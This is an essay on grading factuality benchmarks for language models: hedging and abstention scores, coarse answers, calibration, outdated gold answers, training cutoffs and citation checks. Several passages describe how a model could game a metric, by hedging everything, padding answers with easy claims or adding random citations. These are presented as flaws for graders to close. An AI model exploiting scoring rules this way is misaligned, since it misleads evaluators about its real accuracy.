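These points can be derived in the same way as the Brier score, but from two users instead of a crowd. The first relies on any answer that is more than 20% likely to be right, so she gains 0.8 from a right answer and loses 0.2 from a wrong one. The second relies only on answers that are more than 80% likely to be right, so he gains 0.2 or loses 0.8. Only the first user relies on a hedged answer, so it earns 0.8 if right and loses 0.2 if wrong. Both rely on a flat answer, so it earns 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong, the sum of their points. An examiner who wants hedging to be the best choice between 50% and 90% confidence can use those limits instead. A hedged answer then earns 0.5 or loses 0.5, and a flat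 one earns 0.6 or loses 1.4.

Suppose the examiner decides that a model should lose nothing for a wrong answer if it admitted its doubt, and changes the −0.2 to 0. A hedged answer then earns 0.8p on average, which is more than an abstention earns at any p above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, with "I think" in front of it, earns about 0.002 points on average. This brings back the incentive to guess that binary grading creates, because a model now scores best by never abstaining and by hedging every answer that is less than about 83% likely to be right.

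The opposite mistake is to keep the −0.2 but give a right hedged answer the full point. Hedging then beats a flat answer whenever p is below 100%, so a model would score better by putting "probably" in front of nearly everything. A right hedged answer must earn less than a right flat one, and a wrong hedged answer must score less than an abstention.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes redefining hallucinations as confident errors, so that a suitably hedged mistake would no longer count as one. Its main argument is that abstaining loses too many right answers. In its simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong and can tell its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as current models can. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. Users would still get those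 answers if it hedged instead. Hedging also scores better under the menu above, where answers that are 60% likely to be right earn 0.40 points each when hedged and nothing when withheld.

But if a leaderboard counted only hallucinations in this new sense, a model could get a perfect score by hedging every answer. Yona, Geva and Matias recognise that uniform hedging "provides no signal". They want each hedge to match the model's own uncertainty about that answer, and checking this requires a separate test.

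### Separate marks and half marks

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) scores answers separately for truth and informativeness, using 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For a human participant, 94% of answers were truthful and 87% were both.

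Marking truthfulness and informativeness separately makes an evasive model easy to spot. However, a single score that counts only answers that are both truthful and informative gives zero to both a false answer and "No comment", so it rewards guessing just as binary grading does.

*CRAG* (2024), a test for systems that search for information before answering, gives a perfect answer 1 point, an acceptable one 0.5, a missing one 0 and an incorrect one −1. "Acceptable" means useful despite minor errors, so the half point depends on the answer's quality, regardless of whether the model expressed doubt. The automatic version of the grading gives acceptable answers the full point.

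The credit given for acceptable answers can change a close comparison. Human graders rated ChatGPT Plus's answers 59.8% perfect, 13.3% acceptable and 25.0% incorrect, for a score of 41.5. A system called Meta SG had 52.5%, 9.7% and 16.0%, for a score of 41.4. If acceptable answers earned a full point, the scores would be 48.1 and 46.2, and ChatGPT Plus would lead by about two points instead of being virtually tied.

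Because a "partially correct" answer earns nothing on AA-Omniscience's main index, a model that isn't sure of a decimal place has no reason to round its answer. The grade's boundaries are also odd. In Jackson and colleagues' published grading instructions, "28.1 million" is partially correct when the gold answer is 28, because it gives too much detail. But "1.5" is incorrect when the gold answer is version 1.5.0, even though the instructions describe it as "correct but incomplete".

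### Credit for coarser answers

Someone who doesn't know the exact date a person was born may still know the year. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) gave each question a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England. An answer is accurate if it matches any item on the list, and a separate informativeness score decreases with each less specific item.

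When asked several times for Mark Bils's birth date, ChatGPT gave three different dates, all wrong but all in the right year, 1958. The researchers therefore also tried a method that samples several answers and replies only with what they have in common. Scoring these replies against the longer lists of accepted answers, instead of a single gold answer, raised measured accuracy by nearly 20 points. The gain for ordinary replies was only about 5 points, because models rarely gave coarse answers on their own.

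The scheme still encourages guessing, since a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero for informativeness. Yona, Aharoni and Geva acknowledge that coarse answers are also easier to guess. For example, "Russia" is a decent guess at the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, added an error penalty. A wrong answer loses 1 point however coarse it is, an abstention earns 0, and a right answer earns points for how far it narrows down the possibilities. For dates, they treat an answer that is a thousand years wide as worthless and an exact day as worth 1 point. An answer that covers w years earns

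log(1000/w) / log(1000 × 365).

The table applies this formula to an invented model that is confident about the year someone was born but not the day. The figures are rounded.

| Answer gives | Points if right | Confidence needed to beat abstaining | The model's confidence | Its expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day | 1.00 | 50% | 30% | −0.40 |
| The month and year | 0.73 | 58% | 45% | −0.22 |
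| The year | 0.54 | 65% | 90% | 0.39 |
| The decade | 0.36 | 74% | 95% | 0.29 |
| The century | 0.18 | 85% | 99% | 0.17 |

The model scores highest by giving the year. If it gave only the century, it would almost never be wrong, but it would score less than half as much. Because a coarse answer gets few points when it is right, the model needs to be more confident in it than in a precise answer for the risk to be worthwhile.

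Ellinger and Groh's results show how much partial knowledge ordinary grading misses. Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, got 38% of dates right, but 75% were right when they cut its answers down to the year. Accuracy alone is still a bad measure of coarse answers. Cutting the dates of an even smaller model, LFM2.5-1.2B, down to the century raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%. On Ellinger and Groh's own scale, where 100 is perfect, that model's score rose from −74 to only 3, because a century gives so little information.

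The scale assumes that everyone values the same information. Someone planning a birthday party needs the day and month but not the year, yet the year alone earns more than half the points. Ellinger and Groh also leave out answers of the form "either A or B", although their formula could handle them. An answer that narrowed a birth date down to two days would earn about 0.95 points if one of them was right.

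A coarse answer shows more clearly than a hedge which details are being asserted. As Ellinger and Groh point out, "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. The answer "1879" makes a claim only about the year, but it doesn't show how sure the model is of that year, so a careful reply might need a hedge as well.

### What does "likely" mean?

A grader using the hedging menu only has to judge whether a reply is hedged, but the Brier score also requires turning each hedge into a probability. Measuring linguistic calibration requires the same conversion, since linguistic calibration is the match between how sure a model's wording sounds and how often its answers are right.

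*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) gives each hedge a range of probabilities taken from psychological studies of how people use such words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) instead uses the average of people's ratings. It calls this "suboptimal" because readers differ substantially about what a hedge means, and it suggests describing each hedge by the whole spread of readings.

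Converting a hedge such as "likely" to its average reading gives a lower penalty than scoring each reading separately. Suppose half of readers take "likely" to mean 60% and the other half take it to mean 90%. The average is 75%, so if the answer is right, the Brier penalty is 0.25², or 0.0625. Scoring the two readings separately gives penalties of 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The difference of 0.0225 is the variance of the readings, and it is the same if the answer is wrong. Using the average therefore leaves out the penalty for ambiguous wording, which can affect decisions. For example, a nurse who needs 80% confidence would act on the answer if she took "likely" to mean 90%, but not if she took it to mean 60%.

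A model could avoid this by giving a number, such as "about 75%". In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) prefer words because they fit better into ordinary conversation, and they cite research in which verbal hedges improved people's judgement of how far to trust a model. Numbers and words may each have advantages, and a reply can include both.

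### Matching the model's own doubt

A hedge can also be tested against the model's own uncertainty instead of the gold answer. The usual method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times, and count the share of replies that do not contradict its original claim. This is its confidence in the claim.
2. Have a judge, usually another language model, rate how sure the wording of the claim sounds. This is its decisiveness.
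3. Measure the gap between the two, and average it over all the claims.

A plain average would give too high a score to a model that is usually confident and never hedges, so the score that Eikema and colleagues use groups replies by confidence and weights each group equally. But this doesn't entirely solve the problem of uniform hedging. If confidence is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a model that always sounds certain has an average gap of 50 points between how sure it sounds and how confident it is, while one that always sounds 50% sure has an average gap of only 25. The second model scores better, although readers can't use its hedges to tell which answers to trust.

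Current models do badly on tests of this kind. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models' hedges didn't reliably track their certainty or didn't match what human readers expected. Models may still use these words consistently, but in their own way. For example, a model might say "perhaps" whenever it is 80% sure, and a reader who knew this could still rely on the word.

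Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated a model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. On new questions from the same set, the typical error was between 8 and 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On a different set, the error was between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26. So a reader who had learned what a model's "perhaps" meant in one subject could easily misread it in another.

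Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set to the next, but this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the options. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when they left that option out. The model was much better at telling when to hedge than at choosing between hedges. This supports scoring only two levels, flat and hedged, because finer distinctions between words would mostly be noise.

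A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with its behavior. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that it barely guided whether models answered or abstained.

A model's wording can match its uncertainty perfectly even when its answers are false. A model that repeats the same misconception every time and sounds certain passes the test. Yona, Geva and Matias accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. They see an advantage in not measuring accuracy, because a model can in principle detect its own uncertainty even when it can't detect its errors. But a model that couldn't answer any question and always replied "I don't know" would also pass, so a benchmark has to report accuracy as well.

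### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A one-paragraph answer can contain a dozen claims, some certain and some doubtful. A single grade for the whole answer either ignores small errors or lets one of them cancel the credit for everything else. The obvious alternative is to score each claim separately.

Suppose a paragraph about the bridge makes five claims, of which four are right and one is wrong. Under the hedging menu, it scores 3 points if all five claims are flat, 3.8 if only the wrong one is hedged, and 4 if the wrong one is left out. A blanket warning at the top, such as "some of this may be inaccurate", would presumably count as a hedge on every claim, for a score of 4 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 3. That is no better than the flat paragraph, because the warning loses as much on the four right claims as it saves on the wrong one. A hedge raises the score only when it is on a wrong claim. In reply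 to the objection that users dislike constant hedging, Yona, Geva and Matias similarly argue that a model can flag one date or one line of code and leave the rest alone.

If a grader adds up the points for each claim, a model can raise its score by padding its answer with easy claims, such as that the bridge crosses water. Averaging the points removes that incentive but rewards a model for making one safe claim and stopping. A grader can avoid both problems by listing in advance the facts a good answer should contain. Each missing fact then earns 0, like an abstention, and false additions still lose points. Claims can also depend on each other. If a model confuses two bridges, one mistake may produce five false claims, and the grader has to decide whether to penalise the mistake once or five times.

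Coarser answers work in long texts too. Ellinger and Groh describe two systems from 2026, one by Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv and one by Huang and colleagues. Both split a long answer into claims and make the poorly supported ones less specific. Such a system might change the bridge's opening date to "the 1980s" and keep the paragraph's other details.

### How a grader recognises an abstention

All of these schemes depend on the grader's ability to tell the kinds of reply apart, and even "I don't know" can be hard to identify. Jackson and colleagues' instructions include an example in which the respondent claims not to know who devised a thought experiment but adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, and the reply counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues' instructions count a list of possible answers as incorrect, so the same reply could lose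 a point under their instructions but not under Jackson and colleagues'.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave 12 versions of small open models 1,000 short questions and told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. A language model graded the replies by their content, using SimpleQA's three grades, and a simple program checked whether the first sentence contained a phrase declaring an abstention. On average, 12.7% of replies were graded as abstentions and had such a phrase, while another 7.7% were graded as abstentions without one, so more than a third of the abstentions were undeclared.

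Some of the undeclared abstentions were replies that hit the length limit. Others may have been vague but true, since SimpleQA's grades don't separate such replies from refusals. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so if a stricter grader marked all the undeclared abstentions (7.7% of replies) as wrong, the average score would fall by about 0.23 points per question. For one model that Moon tested separately, the content grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%.

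On 240 randomly chosen replies, the content grader agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a grader that used the program's phrase rule and matched answers against a list. Judging how specific an answer is seems harder. Ellinger and Groh asked two people which answer in each pair was more specific, and the two people agreed on only 68% of the pairs before discussing them.

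When Moon told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the two methods' disagreement over abstentions fell to just 0.4% of replies. But that instruction also made the models abstain far more often, so it changes the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure. Moon recommends that researchers state how they identify abstentions and repeat their main comparisons with a second method they have checked.

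## Correct as of what date?

Even a grader that recognises every kind of reply will mark true answers wrong if its gold answers are out of date. SelfAware, a test released in 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Benchmarks Age* that a model that now correctly answers "India" gets no credit. In SelfAware and four other popular tests, including TruthfulQA, they picked out the questions whose answers can change, had a program search the web for current answers in July 2025, and compared these with the gold answers. The two disagreed on 24% to 64% of these questions, depending on the test.

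The 64% figure for BoolQ, a test from 2019, looks too high. BoolQ contains only yes-or-no questions, so nearly two thirds of the changeable answers would have had to flip in six years. About 10% of the search program's answers that people checked also did not match the evidence it had found. But the problem is probably real even if the figures are inflated, because on 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, GPT-4o-mini's answer agreed with the web search and not with the gold answer.

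Models also repeat answers that used to be true. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported on a BBC study in which ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister after both had left office.

### Three dates for one question

In the port authority case, the chair changed on 1 June 2026, the model's training data end in March, and the question comes on 1 September. Test makers can choose the gold answer in three ways:

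- the truth when someone asks the question, which is the new chair
- the truth when the model's training data end (its cutoff), which is the old chair
- the truth at a date named in the question, as in "Who chaired the authority in March 2026?"

The table scores the three old-name replies under each convention, with the new name for comparison. A wrong answer loses one point.

| Reply | Truth when asked | Truth at the cutoff | Question names March 2026 |
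|---|---|---|---|
| The old name, stated flatly | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The old name "as of March 2026" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The old name, citing an outdated page | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The new name | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The 0 assumes that the grader takes the date into account, since one that only compares names would give −1. If the question specified 1 September instead of March, the last column would match the first.

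If the grader scores answers as of the model's training cutoff, a reply that names the chair without a date earns as much as one that includes the date, so a model gains nothing by adding it. Worse, a model that searched the web and found the new chair's name would lose a point for a true answer. The grader also needs a separate gold answer for each cutoff.

Naming a date in the question avoids these problems and keeps the gold answer correct, because the answer to who chaired the authority in March 2026 will be the same in ten years. But people often leave the date out of their questions, and models can answer dated and undated questions very differently.

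Another option is to store the whole history of each fact. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, did this for 1,342 facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. If a fact has changed since a model's cutoff, they can sort wrong answers into names that were right at the cutoff, names already out of date by then, and names that match no recorded holder. For example, Llama-2 named Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was governor at the model's cutoff, which they put at September 2022, so that mistake is easy to excuse. Llama-2 also named Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left before the cutoff.

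This method would distinguish the old chair from an invented name, though a name that matches nobody may be an alias or reflect a gap in the records. Elbadry and colleagues kept only years in which one holder served throughout, so they would have left out the port authority in 2026. But a test maker with exact dates could calculate the score under any of the three conventions, and could check a claim about March against the records for March.

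### Keeping the answers current

SituatedQA, which Zhang and Choi released in 2021, was an early test of questions whose answers depend on when someone asks them. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) lists it among tests that attach a time or other context to each question. Two tests from 2023 are instead updated regularly to stay current. According to *OKBench* (2025), RealTime QA takes about 30 questions a week from news quizzes such as CNN's. FreshQA has about 600 human-written questions, many of them about fast-changing facts or based on false premises. People regularly update its gold answers, but these can still go out of date between updates.

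Newer tests automate more of this work. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and turns the differences into questions. A database query then confirms that each question has exactly one answer. Models did much worse on facts newer than their training data, and giving them retrieved documents closed only part of the gap.

*LiveNewsBench* (2026) generates questions from recent news for models that can search the web, and people have checked some of its question sets. By design, it includes only questions whose answers won't change, which makes grading easier. It can therefore test whether a model finds a new fact, but not whether it stops repeating an outdated one.

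Other recent tests name a date. *TiMoE* (2025) introduces 10,063 multiple-choice questions covering 2013 to 2024, each with one answer that is right for the year in question. Some of the wrong options are right for other years, so a model's choice can show whether it has the wrong year or the wrong fact. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) separates two skills that such tests measure. A model can be good at reasoning about a time given in the question but bad at matching the present, or the reverse.

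### Vietnam's 2025 reform

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and abolished all 696 of its districts. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) contains 7,995 questions about the change, written from official tables. Nearly all the questions whose answers changed include both the old answer and the new one. The dataset also covers places the reform didn't change, to check that models weren't reporting changes everywhere.

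They also tested 67 models on shorter sets of questions. At least 20 of these had information about the reform, meaning that they gave the new province for at least half of the affected places when the question mentioned the reorganisation. But when asked just for the province of an old address, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Putting "as of" and a recent date before the question often fixed this, and six models then got every answer right.

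*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a similar effect in four open models, using 8,746 changes of office holder. When a model favoured the older name but could still produce the newer one, putting a date before the question led it to give the newer name in 61% to 81% of cases.

An old Vietnamese address names a district that no longer exists, so some models may have taken the question to be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards (the smallest units) by their new names, without a district. For names that had also existed before the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 85% to 93% of replies, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old one for 82%. The question's wording explains the two Claude models' behaviour fairly well, but not DeepSeek's.

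The position of the date matters too. Many chatbots receive today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. With the date there and step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of replies. With the date in the question itself and reasoning on, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. Phan and Nguyen planned these comparisons only after seeing their first results and ran most of them once, but the differences are large.

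If a model gives the old province but can give the new one when someone mentions a date, its training cutoff doesn't explain the error. Its training data contained the newer evidence, but it answered from older evidence.

Replies that give both names also need careful grading. Claude Fable 5.1 often gave the old province and then mentioned the change. Of its replies to the undated questions, 86% contained the new name, but only 2% counted as correct under the strictest measure, which requires the new name alone. A reply such as "Bình Dương, which is now part of Ho Chi Minh City" would fail that measure even though it contains what the user needs to know.

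### What a published cutoff means

Developers often publish a cutoff date for a model, but its knowledge of some sources may stop earlier. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, which is the date that the model's knowledge of a particular source actually reaches. For example, a model with a reported cutoff in 2023 might answer a tax question with the rules for 2022.

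The researchers traced the gap to two causes. Collections of web pages contain a lot of text older than the collection itself, and developers' methods for removing duplicates are imperfect, so many versions of an old page can survive. Less has also been written about recent facts. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) makes this point about medicine, where older findings have had more time to spread through news, follow-up studies and the rest of the internet. If the port authority had appointed its new chair in February 2026, a month before the model's cutoff, the training data might have contained one press release about her and five years of articles about her predecessor.

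*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' effective cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. It ordered the scores by event date and used a statistical method to find where they dropped sharply.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Sharp drops in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
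| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

The stated cutoff date is accurate for Grok 4 but about ten months too late for gpt-oss-120B. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice, from 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023 to 0.93 and then 0.05 on later events. The first drop may partly reflect caution, because the model declined 29% of the questions before it and 47% after it. Asking the models for their cutoffs doesn't help much. Grok 4 answered November 2023, a year too early, and gpt-oss-120B answered September 2021.

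Test makers can also date the questions. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues estimated each question's "first answerable date", the month and year when the information needed to answer it became public. They found that fewer than 2% of the original 6,000 questions first became answerable in 2025. These questions put models with earlier cutoffs at a disadvantage, which they consider reasonable because they think a benchmark should reward recent knowledge.

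The disadvantage is small for a model that recognises what it doesn't know. Abstaining on all the 2025 questions (at most about 120) would leave its index unchanged. Getting them all wrong would lower it by nearly 2 points, which mattered when the best model scored 4.8. But the first answerable date doesn't show when an answer stops being true. A question about the port authority's chair could have been answerable since 2021 and still have the wrong gold answer after June 2026.

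### Is an early cutoff a good excuse?

The flat old name had about a 92% chance of being right five months after the cutoff, but that chance shrinks with time. If a post changes hands at a steady rate of once every T months on average, the chance that the old holder is still there after m months is

e^(−m/T).

Stating the old name without hedging is a good bet while the probability that it is still correct exceeds the confidence threshold t, which lasts for T × ln(1/t) months.

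| Error penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Post that changes every 5 years | Post that changes every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 42 months | 8.3 months |
| 4 | 80% | 13 months | 2.7 months |
| 9 | 90% | 6.3 months | 1.3 months |

An early cutoff can therefore excuse a flat statement about a changeable fact, but only for a limited time, which for some facts is a few weeks. That time is shorter if the model's effective cutoff is earlier than its stated one. With a ten-month gap, like gpt-oss-120B's, the model's knowledge of the port authority would be 15 months old on 1 September. The old name would then have about a 78% chance of being right, which is too low to justify a flat statement at L = 4.

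To use this formula, a model needs a rough idea of how often the fact changes. *How often do Answers Change?* criticises existing tests for classifying information as current or outdated without considering this rate. The model also needs today's date, which it may not have. Even without the date, it can infer that it is always used after its training data end, so its reply should normally include a qualifier such as "as of March 2026".

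Ordinary measures of confidence may not show when a model's answer is outdated. Elbadry and colleagues tested six models with cutoffs from 2022 to 2024. Methods that look for uncertainty or likely errors scored 0.49 to 0.56 at identifying facts that had changed since the cutoff, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activity scored 0.80 to 0.93. The training data couldn't include later changes, so the classifier presumably picked up signs that a fact was likely to change. In a simulation where only 20% of answers could be checked, it found 63% of the outdated facts.

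A model that can search the web has little excuse for an outdated answer, but models don't always look up what they need. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool that returns today's date, with reasoning switched off. Five never used it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, used it for 29% of the questions and gave the old province every time. When the researchers supplied an old and a new passage together, seven small models that had not known about the reform gave outdated answers in 14% to 30% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that had known. A model has no excuse for repeating the old passage when it also has the new one, but it has some excuse if its search found only outdated pages.

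An outdated answer can harm someone who acts on it, even when the mistake is reasonable. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that ChatGPT directed people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed help. The model relied on older, less protective American limits and didn't mention that the EU had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. Their tests put the model's cutoff at about October 2023, so its training data probably didn't include the new limit. A safety officer who followed its advice could still have left workers at risk.

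For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its "timeliness" criterion covers whether a reply is current and whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be stale, so an outdated reply can get some credit. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure, which is serious when people's entitlements depend on it. It also found a handful of clear inconsistencies. Asking every day helps test whether a training cutoff explains a wrong answer, because a chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday about an unchanged fact probably had access to the right answer on both days, unless its developer updated it overnight.

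### Truth now, or what the model could have known?

Grading answers against the facts at the time of asking is better for comparing products. It matches what users need, uses one gold answer for every model, and gives developers a reason to add search and keep their models up to date. It also prevents developers from gaining by publishing an early training cutoff, which they might do if graders excused answers made outdated by later changes.

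Scoring against current facts works less well for comparing how models were built. A model from 2024 without search will do worse each year on questions about current office holders, even though the model hasn't changed. If two models have cutoffs a year apart, a difference in their scores may reflect the age of their data more than the quality of their training. Researchers who want to know how well a model learned from its data, or how often it makes things up, should ask only about facts it could have known.

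They can do this without marking any true answer wrong by leaving out questions whose answers appeared or changed after the earliest cutoff of the models they compare, instead of using the old chair as the gold answer. They should also leave a margin before that cutoff, because a model's knowledge can become sparse long before its stated date. Claude Sonnet 4's scores first dropped nearly two years before its stated cutoff, so a one-year margin would have been too short.

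The questions they leave out are still worth scoring separately, with separate counts for old names, old names given with a date, and invented names. A hospital might learn from those counts that one model's errors come mostly from using last year's guidelines, which a search tool could fix, while another's come from inventing drugs.

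## Should an answer be scored against its source or against the world?

A model that can search the web can name the page behind its answer, and a grader can open that page. Checking the answer against the page is usually much easier than finding out whether the answer is true, but it only measures whether the page supports the answer. A model therefore passes if it faithfully repeats a false page and fails if it states a true fact with no page behind it.

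### The "according to" test

Attribution means that an identified source supports a statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines it under the name Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A system makes a statement s at time t and supplies a set of passages P from a collection such as Wikipedia. The statement is attributable to P if an ordinary reader would agree, at a confidence level the test makers choose, that "According to P, s".

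In the paper's main example, a Wikipedia passage gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. A reader can accept "According to this passage, George Harrison was 25 when the album was released", because it takes only simple arithmetic. A harder case is a passage that gives the running times of three films, which add up to 558 minutes. It supports a claim about the length of the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader already knows that these are the three films in it.

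In conversation, a reply may be as short as "he was 25 years old". The test therefore applies to the full statement that the reply conveys in context. Annotators judge it in two steps:

1. They read the reply and the conversation without the source, and decide whether they can understand everything in the reply. An unclear pronoun is enough to fail it.
2. If the reply passes, they see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information. One unsupported detail or misleading phrase is enough to fail the reply.

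Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because annotators might otherwise use it to make sense of a muddled reply. Five people judge each reply, and the majority decides. The AIS rate covers only replies that annotators could understand, so it can overstate how well a model performs. In one test, annotators understood 43.0% of a small model's replies and found 82.6% of those attributable, so only about 36% of all its replies were both understandable and attributable.

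The time t matters in the port authority case, where the model gives the old chair's name on 1 September 2026 and cites an outdated page. If the page is an official one headed "Our chair" that nobody has updated, an annotator will accept that the old chair holds the post "according to this page", and the false reply passes. If the page has a 2019 date at the top, it supports only a claim about 2019, so a strict annotator should fail the reply. A comparison with the gold answer would mark both replies wrong, while the AIS test separates them, in this case by the quality of their evidence.

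That is partly luck, because the test isn't meant to measure a source's quality. Rashkin and colleagues leave that to other measures and avoid judging whether statements are true.

### Citation precision and recall

Many systems put a citation after each claim, and graders summarize these citations with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a reply about a bridge makes four claims and has four citations:

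| Claim | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1987 | Council web page | Yes |
| It opened in 1987 | Local history book | Yes |
| It is 400 metres long | Engineer's report | Yes |
| It cost £20 million | Newspaper article | No, the article doesn't mention the cost |
| It carries 30,000 vehicles a day | None | No citation to check |

Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%.

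A model could easily exploit either number alone. If it attached ten random links to the traffic figure and one happened to support it, recall would rise to 75%, but precision would fall to 4/14, or 29%. Deleting the two unsupported claims would raise both numbers to 100%, so a grader also has to check that the reply is still useful.

Some claims need two sources read together. If one page gave Harrison's birth date and another gave the album's release date, neither alone would support a claim about his age when the album came out. A grader who checked each citation separately would wrongly fail both.

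Neither number would change if the bridge had really opened in 1991 and both the council and the historian had the date wrong.

### Answering from a supplied document

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can answer from a document alone. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each containing a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), the documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long, or very roughly 24,000 English words. Language models judge each reply, which passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support and the reply properly addresses the request. Without the second condition, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could pass by replying only that the company had faced challenges.

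*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) updated the judges and combined this test with three others, which cover questions about images, ones that need a web search, and ones that models must answer from memory. The results suggest that sticking to a document and knowing facts are quite separate abilities.

| Model | Supported by the document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
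| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

GPT-5 mini beats o3 by 22 points on grounding (first column) but trails it by 41 on the memory questions (second column). The two columns aren't on the same scale, since a single bad claim makes a long reply fail the grounding test, and GPT-5 mini abstained on about two thirds of the memory questions. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that the top grounding score had risen only a little by March 2026, to 76.17% for GPT-5.2.

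Some of the failures are probably the judges' mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 replies, of which people had rated about 79% as grounded. The two judges they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, agreed with the human ratings 76% and 72% of the time. A judge that rated every reply as grounded would have agreed 79% of the time but never caught an error, so the comparison used a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded replies.

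The published figures imply that GPT-5 caught about 46 of the 68 ungrounded replies and wrongly failed about 69 of the 252 grounded ones, so most of the replies it failed were ones people had accepted. The ranking may still be sound if the judges are equally strict with every model, but the percentages may be unreliable.

### Real references that don't support the claim

HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Except on the programming questions, models must supply sources for their factual claims. A language model then looks for each cited work, reads the full text where it can, and checks the claim against it.

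The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported a hallucination rate of about 30% for the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Without search, the model's rate was about 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a rate of 38.2%. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, so these rates can include true claims with the wrong citation. The Decoder misread them as the share of cases with "incorrect information".

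HalluHard also separates references that don't exist from real ones that don't support the claim. The table covers the research questions. The last column is the difference between the other two, assuming that every claim with a non-existent reference counts as a failure.

| Configuration | All failed claims | Reference doesn't exist | Real reference, no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | About 47% |
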